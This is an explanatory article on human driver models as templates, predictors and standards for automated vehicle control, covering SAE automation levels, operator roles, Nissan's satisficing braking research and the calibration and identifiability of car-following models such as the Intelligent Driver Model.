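# Human driver decision-making as a model for automated vehicle control, and the role of the operator

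## What is a driver model, and what roles can the operator have?

A driver model is a description, usually one that a computer can run, of how a person perceives, decides and acts while driving. Developers of automated vehicles, in which software does part or all of the driving, use such models as a template for the vehicle's own control, a way to predict what other road users will do, and a standard of acceptable driving. Developers also make assumptions about the operator, the person who supervises the vehicle, takes over from it or helps it from a distance. Researchers still disagree about whether it is possible to find out how people make decisions while driving, whether a vehicle should make decisions in the same way, and how much developers can expect of the operator.

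### A cut-in, from perception to braking

Suppose a driver is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the overtaking lane of a motorway. A car in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s behind a lorry. The car pulls out and ends up 30 m ahead of the driver. Engineers call this manoeuvre a cut-in and often use it to test automated vehicles.

An attentive driver may have expected the car to change lanes because it was catching up with the lorry or its indicator was flashing. Once the car is in the lane ahead, its image grows in the driver's field of view, which researchers call looming. The driver judges whether easing off the accelerator will be enough, decides to brake, moves a foot to the pedal, and adjusts the pressure as the gap changes.

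Time headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed. Time to collision is the same distance divided by the closing speed, which is the difference between the two vehicles' speeds.

- Time headway: 30 m ÷ 30 m/s = 1 s
- Time to collision: 30 m ÷ (30 − 20) m/s = 3 s

If neither vehicle changes speed, they collide in 3 seconds. If the other car were also travelling at 30 m/s, the headway would still be 1 second, but the gap would not be closing, so they would not collide. A short time to collision means that somebody has to act now, while a short headway leaves little time to respond if the car ahead brakes later.

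The decisions in this episode differ in scale. In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels, which still underlie *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a widely used vocabulary from the engineering association SAE International. At the strategic level, the driver decides whether to travel, when, and by which route. At the tactical level, the driver manoeuvres in traffic, which includes picking a speed, checking the mirrors and deciding whether to overtake. At the operational level, the driver makes split-second corrections to steering, brake and accelerator. In the cut-in, taking this motorway at this hour was a strategic choice. The choices to drive at 30 m/s and to brake instead of changing lanes are tactical, and the pressure on the pedal is operational.

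*Generic Intelligent Driver Support* (Michon and Kuiken, 1992) calls the same levels planning and navigation, manoeuvring, and vehicle control. Its electronic co-driver project supported these levels with a navigation system, a collision avoidance system, and control of speed and heading, respectively. SAE International groups the tactical and operational levels as the dynamic driving task. Its automation levels concern only that task, so a navigation system that picks the route does not raise a car's automation level.

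A driver model puts some part of this sequence into a form that a computer can run. It can be as simple as a rule that the driver waits 1 second and then brakes at 3 m/s² whenever time to collision falls below 4 seconds (invented numbers). In the cut-in, the gap shrinks to 20 m during the wait. Removing the closing speed of 10 m/s then takes 10² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 16.7 m, so the cars miss each other by about 3 m. With a wait of 1.5 seconds, only 15 m remain when braking starts, and the cars collide at a closing speed of about 3 m/s. Since half a second can decide whether the cars collide, it matters a good deal what starts a driver's reaction and how long the reaction takes.

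Michon and Kuiken date the first serious formal models to the mid-1960s. These models treated the driver as a servo-control, a mechanism that continually corrects an error. They predicted lane keeping and car following fairly precisely under ideal conditions, but they could not adapt. Some later models added a conditional switch, of the form "IF the road turns icy, THEN reset the parameters". A complete model would have to cover far more. McKnight and Adams's 1970 task analysis divided driving into some 1,700 elementary subtasks.

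### Three uses of a driver model

When a driver model serves as a template, the vehicle uses it to make its own decisions. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead. It follows a human template if its designers base the gap on what drivers prefer. In 1987, Michon had a more ambitious goal of a robot driver that could pass its licence examination in the year 2000. Five years later, Michon and Kuiken conceded that this was "a somewhat exalted and farfetched undertaking".

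A driver model can be used to predict what other drivers will do. For example, an automated vehicle in the overtaking lane needs to estimate whether the car behind the lorry is about to pull out. Developers also need large numbers of simulated drivers, because road testing alone takes too long. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate, based on German fatal accidents, that a vehicle would have to cover 6.62 billion test kilometres to prove, at a significance level of 5%, that it is about twice as good as human-driven ones. The simplest simulated cars replay recorded trajectories and don't react to their surroundings. Car-following models adjust their speed to the traffic, lane-changing models add sideways moves, and the most elaborate models also simulate how the driver takes in information, including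 moments of distraction.

Sometimes the person to predict is sitting in the vehicle. In shared control, driver and automation act on the vehicle together. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, describe a common scheme in which the vehicle receives a weighted mix of both inputs:

input to vehicle = λ × (driver's input) + (1 − λ) × (automation's input)

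λ is the weight given to the driver's steering. When it is 1, the driver has full control, and when it is 0, the automation does. If the driver steers 4 degrees and the automation 2 degrees, a λ of 0.75 produces 3.5 degrees. To choose its own share well, the controller needs a model that predicts the driver's next action from the path the driver wants to follow and the current state of the car.

A driver model can serve as a standard for judging the vehicle. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027. The central principle of the January 2026 draft, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation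 on automated driving systems* (2026), is that the system must perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". One way to apply this principle is to model such a driver, known as a reference driver, and compare the vehicle with the model. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal from May 2026 that the guidance also recognise behaviour-based approaches.

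A model can serve one of these purposes and fail at the others. One example is the simulated driver who waits 1.5 seconds and hits the other car. If many people on that road react that late, the model predicts them well, and a simulation without such drivers would be too easy a test. The same model is too lenient as a standard, because an automated vehicle could meet it and still have a crash that an alert person would avoid. As a template, it would make the vehicle wait 1.5 seconds even though its sensors had already measured the gap.

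Wang, Guo and colleagues set different requirements for simulated traffic and for reference drivers. Simulated traffic should include aggressive drivers, defensive drivers and human error. A reference driver should be based on data from skilled people in critical situations, since routine driving rarely shows the best that a person can do. It should also not be too cautious, because a vehicle held to that standard would make poor progress through traffic.

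A model can fit recorded driving closely and still not be good enough, even for prediction. Wang, Guo and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated model may produce human-like trajectories but fail to interact properly with the vehicles around it. In a merge, for example, it might keep to a typical speed but never make room. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) distinguishes behavioural models, which describe what the driver does, from cognitive models, which describe the mental activity behind it. The agency adds that many American researchers would not entirely accept this split, since one model can combine both. A behavioural model can often predict what drivers will do without explaining why, which matters little while conditions stay the same. But once automated vehicles that drive in unfamiliar ways join the traffic, a model that only reproduces past behaviour gives no reason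 to expect that people will keep driving as they did.

### The SAE levels

The SAE scale runs from 0 to 5 and sorts automation by how the system and the person divide the dynamic driving task.

| Level | What the system does while it is on | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; it may warn or briefly intervene in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving, supervise, and step in at once when necessary |
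| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, deal with whatever the system misses, and step in at once when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Stay ready, and take over in good time after a request or an evident vehicle failure |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if it cannot go on | Nothing |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Nothing |

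At Level 1, with adaptive cruise control on, the system may brake for a car that cuts in, but the driver has to steer and check that the braking is strong enough. At Level 2, the driver no longer needs to steer continuously but must still keep watch. At Level 3, the driver may look away and has to respond only to a takeover request, the signal to resume control, or to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. SAE International explains the difference with the example of a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even if they haven't been monitoring it.

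A Level 3 system must also keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. The cut-in leaves 3 seconds before impact, so the system cannot rely on the person and has to brake by itself.

The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the system to do, so the level is not a grade of quality, and no road test can measure it. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and the duties of the person in the driver's seat change with each.

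### The operator's roles

SAE International avoids the word "operator" and leaves it undefined. Its legal meanings vary widely, as the 2026 glossary *Automated Driving Roles* documents. Depending on the jurisdiction, the operator may be a person, a company or a permit holder, and in Florida and Texas the automated system itself counts as the operator for purposes of traffic law. Here the operator is always a human being, inside the vehicle or outside it, who may have any of these roles:

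- Driver: performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time.
- Supervisor: a driver at Level 1 or 2 who monitors the system and corrects it. If ACC fails to keep its distance in a curve, the supervisor brakes. SAE International treats supervising as part of the driver's role.
- Fallback for a takeover request: the person in the driver's seat at Level 3, who need not watch the road but must be qualified to drive and able to respond. SAE International's term is "fallback-ready user".
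- Passenger: has no part in driving, even when sitting in the driver's seat of a car at Level 4. The car may offer to hand back control, but the passenger does not have to accept. This is the limiting case, an operator with nothing left to do.
- Remote assistant: advises the vehicle from elsewhere when it meets a situation it cannot manage. If a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane, the assistant can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the vehicle to proceed. The assistant does not steer or brake. A person who does so from a distance is a remote driver.

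One person can take on several of these roles in a single trip, for example by driving to the motorway, supervising a Level 2 system there, acting as the fallback in a traffic jam and then driving again. The roles describe what designers expect people to do, but people may not always be able to do it well, especially when they are supervising and have little to do but watch.

### Disengagement and inattention

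Writers on automated driving use "disengaged" in two senses. A system disengages when automated control ends, whether the system or the operator ends it. A driver is disengaged after losing track of the road. SAE International uses both senses in one example, where a Level 4 system on a tight curve disengages gradually as the user shows, by steering, that he or she is "fully re-engaged" in the driving task. It is clearer to use "disengagement" only for the end of automated control and to call the driver inattentive.

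Driver inattention and system disengagement can each happen without the other. If a driver ignores the road while adaptive cruise control (ACC) is on, the system stays on and, as SAE International specifies, the person is still the driver. An attentive driver may also switch ACC off before a busy junction. Some Level 2 cars link inattention to disengagement by braking to a full stop when the driver shows no sign of still supervising.

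It is dangerous for a system to disengage while the driver is inattentive, and the automation level affects how much warning the driver gets. In one of SAE International's examples, a camera fails in a Level 1 steering system. The system displays a message and disengages at the same moment, so the driver must steer immediately. When a radar sensor fails at Level 3, the system issues a takeover request, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds.

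The operator's power to end automated control also depends on the level of automation. Up to Level 3, the system must disengage as soon as the operator asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay. For instance, a vehicle in a fast convoy with very small gaps may leave the convoy before handing over control, since a human driver might not be able to keep such gaps safely.

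## Can an engineer find a driver's decision rules and build a controller from them?

In the late 1990s, researchers at a Nissan laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to find drivers' decision rules and build an adaptive cruise control (ACC) system from them. They wanted one driver model to serve as a template for the ACC and predict when the driver would take over from it. *Brake Initiation and Braking Dynamics* (Goodrich, Boer and Inoue, 1998) reports the experiments and the mathematics. *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation* (Goodrich and Boer, 2003) uses the results to argue that engineers should design automation around the skills people already have. The researchers found a rule that separated braking from ordinary driving fairly well. They had more trouble with the controller because its best settings changed from one situation to the next. Their argument about safety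 relies on indirect evidence.

### Three skills and the switches between them

Goodrich and Boer divide the control of speed into three skills. The driver uses only one at a time:

- Speed regulation: holding a chosen speed.
- Headway regulation: following another vehicle at a preferred time headway.
- Braking to avoid a collision: responding to a serious disturbance, such as an emergency stop by the car ahead.

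Easing off the accelerator counts as headway regulation, so the third skill begins when the driver presses the brake. The model does not include swerving.

Each skill has its own mental model, which consists of the situation as the driver perceives it, the available actions, and their expected consequences in order of preference. The researchers arrange these models in three levels taken from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. At the skill-based level, the driver works the pedals. At the rule-based level, the driver monitors whether the current skill still suits the traffic and switches to another if it doesn't. The knowledge-based level covers broader supervision, such as dividing attention between the road and a phone call, and the researchers left it for later work.

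Some switches are discretionary, as when a driver who has followed the same car for a long time decides to overtake. Others are mandatory, as when traffic suddenly slows and the driver can no longer hold the present speed. The Nissan experiments concentrated on the mandatory switch to braking, because a driver using ACC has to recognise the same moment to step in.

A driver can apply a rule only to things that he or she can perceive. The researchers therefore described the situation by time headway and the inverse of time to collision. They calculated the inverse as:

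inverse time to collision = (v_A − v_B) ÷ R

R is the gap, v_A is the driver's own speed and v_B is the speed of the car ahead. The inverse is easier to work with because when both cars travel at the same speed, time to collision is infinite but its inverse is 0. The inverse is positive when the gap is closing and negative when it is opening. In the earlier cut-in example, with a headway of 1 second, a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the inverse is 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33 per second.

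### A test of "good enough"

The rule for switching comes from satisficing decision theory, in which a person accepts any option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea, described a person who compares each option with a set level of aspiration. In *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, Goodrich and Boer (2000) instead compare two properties of the same option, which they call "accuracy" (conformity to a standard) and "liability" (exposure to something undesirable). These work much like benefit and cost, and an option is good enough if its accuracy outweighs its liability.

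There is a practical reason to think drivers decide this way. In *Modeling Driver Behavior with Different Degrees of Automation*, Boer and Hoedemaeker point out that a person looking for the best option has to compare all of them, while a person who is satisficing can judge each option separately and stop at the first acceptable one. Often that is whatever the driver is already doing, which leaves more attention for the road. They apply the same comparison to the choice of route, with speed, pleasure and thrill on one side, and risk, workload, expense and social disapproval on the other.

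For braking, the test is whether

accuracy ≥ b × liability

Accuracy depends on the inverse time to collision. The researchers link it to making good progress, since a driver who is hardly closing on the car ahead is going about as fast as the traffic allows. Liability depends on the headway, and they link it to danger, since a short headway leaves little room for error even if the gap is steady. The number b sets the weight given to liability. While the inequality holds, the driver can keep regulating speed or headway, but when it fails, the driver has to brake.

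Goodrich and colleagues estimated both functions from what drivers did after another car cut in. They first collected two sets of situations. The braking set contained the headway and inverse time to collision at each moment when a driver started to brake. The nominal set contained the values at each moment when a driver stopped braking, plus the starting values from trials in which the driver never braked. They then calculated:

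accuracy at a given inverse time to collision = share of the nominal set with a higher value

liability at a given headway = share of the braking set with a longer headway

The researchers reasoned that a driver who accepts one closing rate should also accept any slower one, and that a driver who brakes at one headway should also brake at any shorter one. They smoothed each set of results with an S-shaped curve.

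Suppose 5% of the nominal set had an inverse time to collision above 0.33, and 60% of the braking set had a headway longer than 1 second (invented numbers). With b at 0.53, the liability side of the test for the cut-in is 0.53 × 0.60, or about 0.32. Accuracy is 0.05, which is lower, so the driver should brake. Now suppose the car that cut in was travelling at 33 m/s. The headway is still 1 second, so liability is unchanged, but the gap is opening and the inverse time to collision is −0.1. If 80% of the nominal set had a higher value than that, accuracy is 0.80 and the driver does not need to brake.

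### Cut-ins in a simulator and on a test track

In the simulator experiment, ten people steered along a six-mile motorway with other traffic while conventional cruise control held the car at about 20 m/s (72 km/h). From time to time, a car overtook and cut in at a headway of 0.5, 1.25 or 2 seconds and at one of four relative speeds. The participants could leave the cruise control on, switch it off and slow down gently, or brake.

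The rule classified over 85% of the samples correctly. It made the fewest errors, about 10%, with b at 0.20, but in most of them the driver braked when the rule predicted no braking (8.1% of samples). With b at 0.53, the total rose to 13.3%, made up of 8.4% false alarms and 4.9% missed braking. The two kinds of error add up to the total in both cases, so they must be shares of all samples. The rule therefore missed more than 4.9% of the braking cases with b at 0.53.

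Simulated braking also differs from real braking. The participants often braked for much longer than necessary, probably because the brakes felt soft and the stationary simulator gave no sensation of slowing down. One participant, who had driven racing cars, behaved so differently that the researchers left this driver out of the average curves. They presumed that the driver kept one foot on each pedal.

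The researchers also tested the rule in real cars on a closed track, with two professional drivers. Each driver started at an assigned speed and gap behind a car travelling at a constant 50 or 70 km/h. When a chime rang, the driver had to settle at a natural following distance, as if the car ahead had just cut in. This time the rule produced one false alarm and no missed detections.

The score is impressive, but the task was easier than a real cut-in. No car changed lanes, the drivers had been watching the car ahead all along, and the chime signalled exactly when to respond. In both experiments, the researchers also chose the curves and the value of b to suit the same data they then classified. The scores show that a fairly simple boundary can separate braking from other driving in those data, but not how well it would predict a new driver's behaviour.

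In the track test, the two professionals did differ consistently in how closely they followed. One kept an average headway of 1.47 seconds and the other 2.01 seconds, and neither headway changed much with speed. At 70 km/h, the difference is about 10 m. An ACC that copied one driver would therefore follow too closely or too far back for the other.

It is less certain that the researchers found the quantities on which drivers base their decision. In an earlier track test with real cut-ins, brake pressure correlated almost equally with inverse time to collision (0.92) and closing speed (0.90). The researchers also used simple regression models to tell braking from other driving. A model that used headway and closing speed was wrong for 3% to 9% of the measurements in each of four recordings. With inverse time to collision in place of closing speed, the errors ranged from 1% to 23%. Goodrich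 and colleagues still preferred inverse time to collision, for sensible reasons that came from outside the recordings. They preferred it partly because people can perceive it directly from looming. They also noted that the regression covered the whole braking manoeuvre, although they were mainly interested in its start.

### A controller that brakes like a person

The satisficing test predicts when a driver will brake but not how hard. To study the braking, Goodrich and colleagues plotted each manoeuvre with headway on the horizontal axis and inverse time to collision on the vertical. The human drivers' manoeuvres formed a smooth, counterclockwise curve. Drivers first braked until the gap stopped shrinking, then let it open to the headway they preferred, and finally matched the speed of the car ahead.

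The researchers reproduced this curve with model predictive control, a method in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead. Theirs looked two seconds ahead in steps of half a second. It calculated the sequence of pedal inputs with the lowest total cost, applied the first input and then started again with new measurements. In simplified form, the cost of each step was:

q₁ × (inverse time to collision)² + q₂ × (headway − preferred headway)² + s₁ × (acceleration)² + s₂ × (change in pedal position)²

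The first two terms penalise a closing gap and the wrong headway, and the last two penalise harsh braking and abrupt pedal movements. If q₁ and q₂ are large compared with s₁ and s₂, the car brakes hard and reaches its target quickly, which people would probably find safe but uncomfortable. Reducing q₁ and q₂ makes the ride gentler, but it may feel unsafe.

The complete model starts braking according to a rule that accepts anything good enough, then switches to a controller that searches for the optimal way to brake.

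With suitable weights, the controller came close to the recorded curves and brake pressures. But the best weights differed between trials, so the researchers did not find one set of preferences that explained all the braking manoeuvres. The standard deviation of s₁, the penalty on harsh braking, was 69% of its mean, compared with 16% for q₁ and q₂, and its best value depended on the headway and time to collision at the start. The researchers concluded that the controller would probably need different settings for different situations, and that other methods were worth trying. They compared the controller only with recordings and did not test whether people would like riding with it.

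### Why a more capable ACC could be less safe

Drivers start ACC themselves and usually have to end it too when the traffic becomes too difficult. Goodrich and Boer call this management by exception, a term they take from the automation researcher Nadine Sarter. It works only if the operator can easily recognise the system's limits. Otherwise, they recommend management by consent, in which the system conveys its limits in advance and clearly indicates when it stops. Automated parking suits management by consent because everybody can see when the car is parked.

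The first hypothesis is that attentive drivers find it easiest to intervene when the automation's limits match those of some of their own skills. For ACC, the system would regulate speed and headway but leave hard braking to the driver. An experienced driver already knows when to switch from following a car to braking for it. If the ACC reaches its limit at the same point, the driver doesn't have to learn anything new.

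An ACC with narrower limits would be of little use, and one with quite different limits would require training. Goodrich and Boer are most concerned about a system that handles everything the driver would do without braking, and some of the braking too. Suppose an ACC can brake at up to 3 m/s² (an invented number). It will handle most situations in which the driver would normally brake, and the driver gets used to leaving them to the car. If the car ahead then makes an emergency stop that requires 6 m/s², the first moments look much like the earlier cases, so the driver may wait to see whether the ACC can handle it. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 10 m for every second the driver waits.

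Goodrich and Boer call this a "wait and see" attitude and find evidence of it in Lena Nilsson's 1995 simulator study. The ACC in that study had limited braking ability. According to Goodrich and Boer, its users expected too much of it, and most did not step in until they received a warning. Nilsson found that lower alertness could not explain the collisions.

Carsten and Nilsson (2001), in *Safety Assessment of Driver Assistance Systems*, describe a study in which twenty drivers approached a stationary queue on a motorway, ten with ACC and ten without. Five of the drivers with ACC crashed into the queue, compared with one of those without. The researchers had set the ACC not to detect stationary objects. It had handled similar situations earlier in the drive, and the drivers realised too late that it would not do so this time.

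The result supports the hypothesis only weakly. If ACC made no difference, six crashes among twenty drivers would still be split at least this unevenly about one time in seven. A similar experiment with 56 drivers at Loughborough University makes chance a less likely explanation. In that experiment, the drivers with ACC had a significantly shorter minimum time to collision with a stationary queue.

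It is also unclear whether the ACC's ability to brake caused the crashes in Nilsson's study. The system could not detect the queue, so it would have failed however strong its brakes were. Drivers might have trusted an ACC without brakes just as much if it had slowed down smoothly behind moving cars. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give some drivers an ACC whose limit matches their own boundary between braking and not braking, give others an ACC that goes beyond it, and compare how late they intervene. Goodrich and Boer report no such comparison. Their other evidence is that people have long used conventional cruise control and can evidently take over from it, and that drivers in the cut-in experiments had a recognisable braking boundary. Neither shows that moving the system's limit away from this boundary makes drivers slower to intervene.

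Other evidence gives the concern some support. Carsten and Nilsson report that some ACC systems could brake as hard as drivers do in 80% or 90% of their braking. Drivers who experience this may come to regard the ACC as a collision avoidance system. The problem may also persist outside the laboratory. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) reports that many drivers have only a rudimentary understanding of the system and trust it too much, although many ACC experiments tested people who had never used it before. Experienced users may have learned some of its limits.

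The hypothesis concerns only how easily people intervene, so even if it is correct, weaker ACC braking may not make a car safer overall. An ACC that brakes harder can prevent a crash when the driver reacts late for a reason other than relying on the system. The net effect depends on how often the extra braking is sufficient and how often drivers wait too long because they are relying on it.

It also applies only to drivers who are paying attention. Goodrich and Boer acknowledge that people sometimes miss the signs that they should act, for instance when tired or stressed. They suggest that having to steer keeps ACC users from looking away for too long. This argument works for a Level 1 system but not for one that also steers.

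A designer who still wants a more capable ACC could train drivers to recognise its limits or add a warning. Goodrich and Boer doubt that training would work for every driver. They consider a warning more promising, but a badly timed one could make the problem worse, since drivers might learn to wait for it.

### Do people prefer a car that drives as they do?

The second hypothesis is that drivers understand and prefer an ACC that controls the car as a person would. Goodrich and Boer compared professional drivers with two fairly simple controllers that adjusted speed according to the difference between the actual and desired gaps. In one trial, the test driver objected that the car braked too hard when it was barely closing on the vehicle ahead. In another, the car braked, coasted and braked again, which felt awkward and unnatural. Neither manoeuvre followed the smooth, counterclockwise curve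 of human braking.

These complaints are useful to an engineer, but they support only part of the hypothesis. They show that drivers dislike certain kinds of braking that people normally avoid. The experiment did not test whether drivers would like a smooth controller less if it did not resemble a human driver.

Carsten and Nilsson report that in a Michigan field test, the most aggressive drivers used ACC relatively little, in all probability because its shortest headway setting was 1.1 seconds and they preferred 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. This is some evidence for the hypothesis from ordinary use. It also shows a difficulty with using drivers as a template, because an ACC that suited these drivers would have to tailgate.

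Nissan later took part in HumanDrive, a British project that returned to the idea of human-like control. For that project, Wei, Paschalidis and Merat built a new car-following controller, described in *Human-like Decision Making and Motion Control for Smooth and Natural Car Following* (2023). They started from the Wiedemann model, in which drivers do not notice very small changes in the gap or relative speed. A following driver therefore drifts between two thresholds, slowing down after noticing the gap closing and speeding up after noticing it opening.

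To set the model's parameters, the researchers recorded people in a driving simulator following a slow bus that they were not allowed to overtake. Two of the sixteen volunteers withdrew with motion sickness during practice, and two more reported it during the drive behind the bus. The researchers then used the model to set limits for a controller that, like the one from 1998, plans a short way ahead. In three test scenarios, the controller followed the vehicle ahead smoothly and in a human-like way. This shows that engineers can build such a controller, but not that people prefer it.

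Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, did ask people what they preferred. Twenty-four drivers first drove through a simulated stretch of British town and country roads. They then rode along the same roads in four automated drives:

- a conventional controller that kept to the centre of the lane
- a slow human-like controller
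- a fast human-like controller
- a replay of the participant's own driving, which the researchers did not identify as such

The human-like controllers were based on recordings of 35 other drivers. They applied satisficing to steering by allowing any combination of speed and lane position that left enough time before the car would cross the edge of its lane. Whenever the road changed, a beep prompted participants to press one button if the driving felt safe, natural and comfortable, and another if it did not.

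The replay received the most approval, averaging 0.70 positive presses each time a participant met a given road situation. The fast human-like controller averaged 0.56, and this was the only statistically significant difference in overall approval among the replay and the two human-like controllers. The researchers left the conventional controller out of this comparison because it could not steer around parked cars or roadworks. On narrow country roads, participants complained more about both human-like controllers when bends were sharper, but not about the conventional one. The researchers suggest that the human-like controllers cut corners, as drivers commonly do, and that the participants preferred as passengers to stay in the centre of the lane.

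The experiment had no moving traffic, so it did not test headway or braking, and it tested the second hypothesis only in a broad sense. The participants seem to have liked their own driving more than an average of other people's, but the earlier studies reviewed by Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues did not always find this. In one, drivers aged 25 to 45 found a replay of their own driving more comfortable, but those over 60 were more positive about somebody else's. In another, people on average preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did.

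## Do recordings of driving show how the driver decides?

The Nissan researchers could describe braking with either closing speed or inverse time to collision, and they could not tell from their recordings which one the drivers used. Much larger datasets leave similar doubts. Engineers usually calibrate a driver model, which means adjusting its parameters until a simulated car moves as much like the recorded one as possible. Even a close match does not reveal the driver's reasons, since a driver with different reasons might have moved the same way. Researchers call a model identifiable if the available data can single out one set of parameter values.

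A method can even predict well without describing a decision. In *A Comparative Study of Data-Driven Human Driver Lateral Control Models*, Okamoto and Tsiotras compared four machine-learning methods for predicting the force that one person in a simulator would apply to the steering wheel a fifth of a second later. They also tested repeating the last measured value. Repetition did better than two of the methods and about as well as a third. Only the fourth, a small neural network, clearly beat it. Repetition would probably do badly over longer periods, since it ignores the road.

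### One gap, many drivers

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) has parameters with plain meanings, but a recording may still not determine them. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced it to simulate motorway congestion. In its usual form, it calculates the driver's acceleration at each moment as:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ − (s* ÷ s)²]

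s* = s₀ + v × T + (v × Δv) ÷ (2 × √(a × b))

- v is the driver's speed and v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road.
- s is the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap the driver wants at that moment.
- s₀ is the gap the driver leaves at a standstill, and T is the desired time headway.
- Δv is the closing speed.
- a is the maximum acceleration and b the comfortable rate of braking.

On an empty road, s is very large, so the last term in the brackets is close to zero and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. When the gap is much shorter than the driver wants, the same term outweighs the others and the car brakes.

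Suppose a driver with a desired speed of 30 m/s follows another car at a steady 20 m/s. The acceleration and the closing speed are both 0, and the equation reduces to:

s = (s₀ + v × T) ÷ √(1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴)

- With a headway of 1.5 s and a standstill gap of 2 m: (2 + 30) ÷ 0.896 = 35.7 m
- With a headway of 1.4 s and a standstill gap of 4 m: (4 + 28) ÷ 0.896 = 35.7 m

A longer recording would not help tell these two drivers apart. The recording also contains no information about a or b, because a multiplies a bracket that equals 0, and b appears only in a term multiplied by the closing speed, which is also 0. Even the desired speed is uncertain, since a driver who would like to travel at 40 m/s, with a headway of 1.63 s and a standstill gap of 2 m, also ends up about 35.7 m behind.

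These drivers behave differently as soon as the traffic changes. Suppose the car ahead has slowed to 15 m/s and the gap is still 35.7 m. If a and b are both 1 m/s², the first driver in the example brakes at about 4.5 m/s². If a is 2 m/s² and b is 3 m/s², the same driver brakes at about 2.7 m/s². An engineer who had recorded only steady following would have no basis for choosing between the two predictions.

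### What the recording has to contain

A stop at a red light would distinguish the two headway settings, since one driver would stop 2 m behind the car ahead and the other 4 m. Steady following at a second speed would also work, but at 10 m/s the predicted gaps are 17.1 m and 18.1 m, and measurement errors could hide a 1 m difference. The engineer needs a stretch of open road to find the desired speed. The engineer also needs to see the driver accelerate freely and approach slower vehicles to find a and b.

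Real recordings often lack some of these situations. Treiber and Kesting (2013), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, fitted the IDM to a drive through a German city in which the driver spent 72% of the time following another car, 2% approaching one and none cruising at a free speed. The best fit gave a desired speed of about 1,000 km/h, because the driver never had room to go faster and any high value fitted equally well. When Treiber and Kesting fixed the desired speed and the braking parameter in advance, the other parameters hardly changed. They recommend fixing a parameter this way whenever the data contain no information about it.

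In *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021) found mathematically that perfect measurements could in principle determine the parameters of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) from almost any starting point. If the driver starts out following at a constant speed and distance, the parameters can be determined only if the vehicle ahead changes speed.

They then looked for the two most different parameter sets that would produce practically the same gaps behind a vehicle with varying speed. For the IDM, the two sets were fairly similar. One had a standstill gap of 10.6 m and a headway of 2.79 s, and the other had 8.4 m and 2.90 s, the same trade-off as in the example above. In a simpler model, where acceleration depends only on the gap and the closing speed, one parameter could be 130 or 600 without any visible effect. When the researchers allowed for measurement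 errors, the possible IDM settings moved further apart. They tested only one starting position and one series of speed changes, so other experiments might be better or worse at distinguishing between parameter sets.

The estimates also depend on the fitting method. Treiber and Kesting fitted the IDM to one recording in two ways. Matching the acceleration at each moment gave a maximum acceleration of 0.51 m/s² and a comfortable braking of 1.47 m/s². Matching the gaps over the whole drive gave 1.46 and 0.63 m/s², respectively. The same driver therefore appears to accelerate sluggishly and brake firmly in the first fit, and to do the opposite in the second. Treiber and Kesting trust the fit to the whole drive more, because small measurement errors in speed become large errors in acceleration.

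### How well do the models fit?

In *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, Kesting and Treiber (2008) fitted the IDM and the Velocity Difference Model to recordings of three drivers in Stuttgart, each covering four to seven minutes of stop-and-go traffic. The simulated gaps differed from the real ones by 11% to 29%, depending on the driver, the model and the measure of error. For one driver, the two models had errors of 26.2% and 26.7%, so the fit gave almost no reason to prefer one model over the other.

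Other studies have had the same difficulty. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) reports errors of 8.3% to 12.5% for the IDM and a similar model on American trajectory data, with neither clearly better. In *An active inference model of car following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues compared the IDM with two neural networks that imitate recorded driving and with a model based on active inference, a theory that people act to bring about the observations they expect and prefer. The active inference model predicted drivers' behavior significantly better than the IDM, but in three of four evaluations it was only about as accurate as the neural networks, which contain no theory of the driver. A model's accuracy is weak evidence for its explanation of driving when quite different models are about as accurate, though poor accuracy can still count against a model.

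Kesting and Treiber also found that the IDM fitted about equally well with or without a reaction time, unless the delay was long enough to make the simulated car crash. People typically take about a second to react, but Kesting and Treiber suggest that drivers make up for the delay by anticipating what the car ahead will do. In ordinary traffic, then, a model of a driver who reacts instantly can match a real driver who reacts late but anticipates well. If the car ahead does something unexpected, anticipation no longer helps, and the modelled driver would start braking before the real one.

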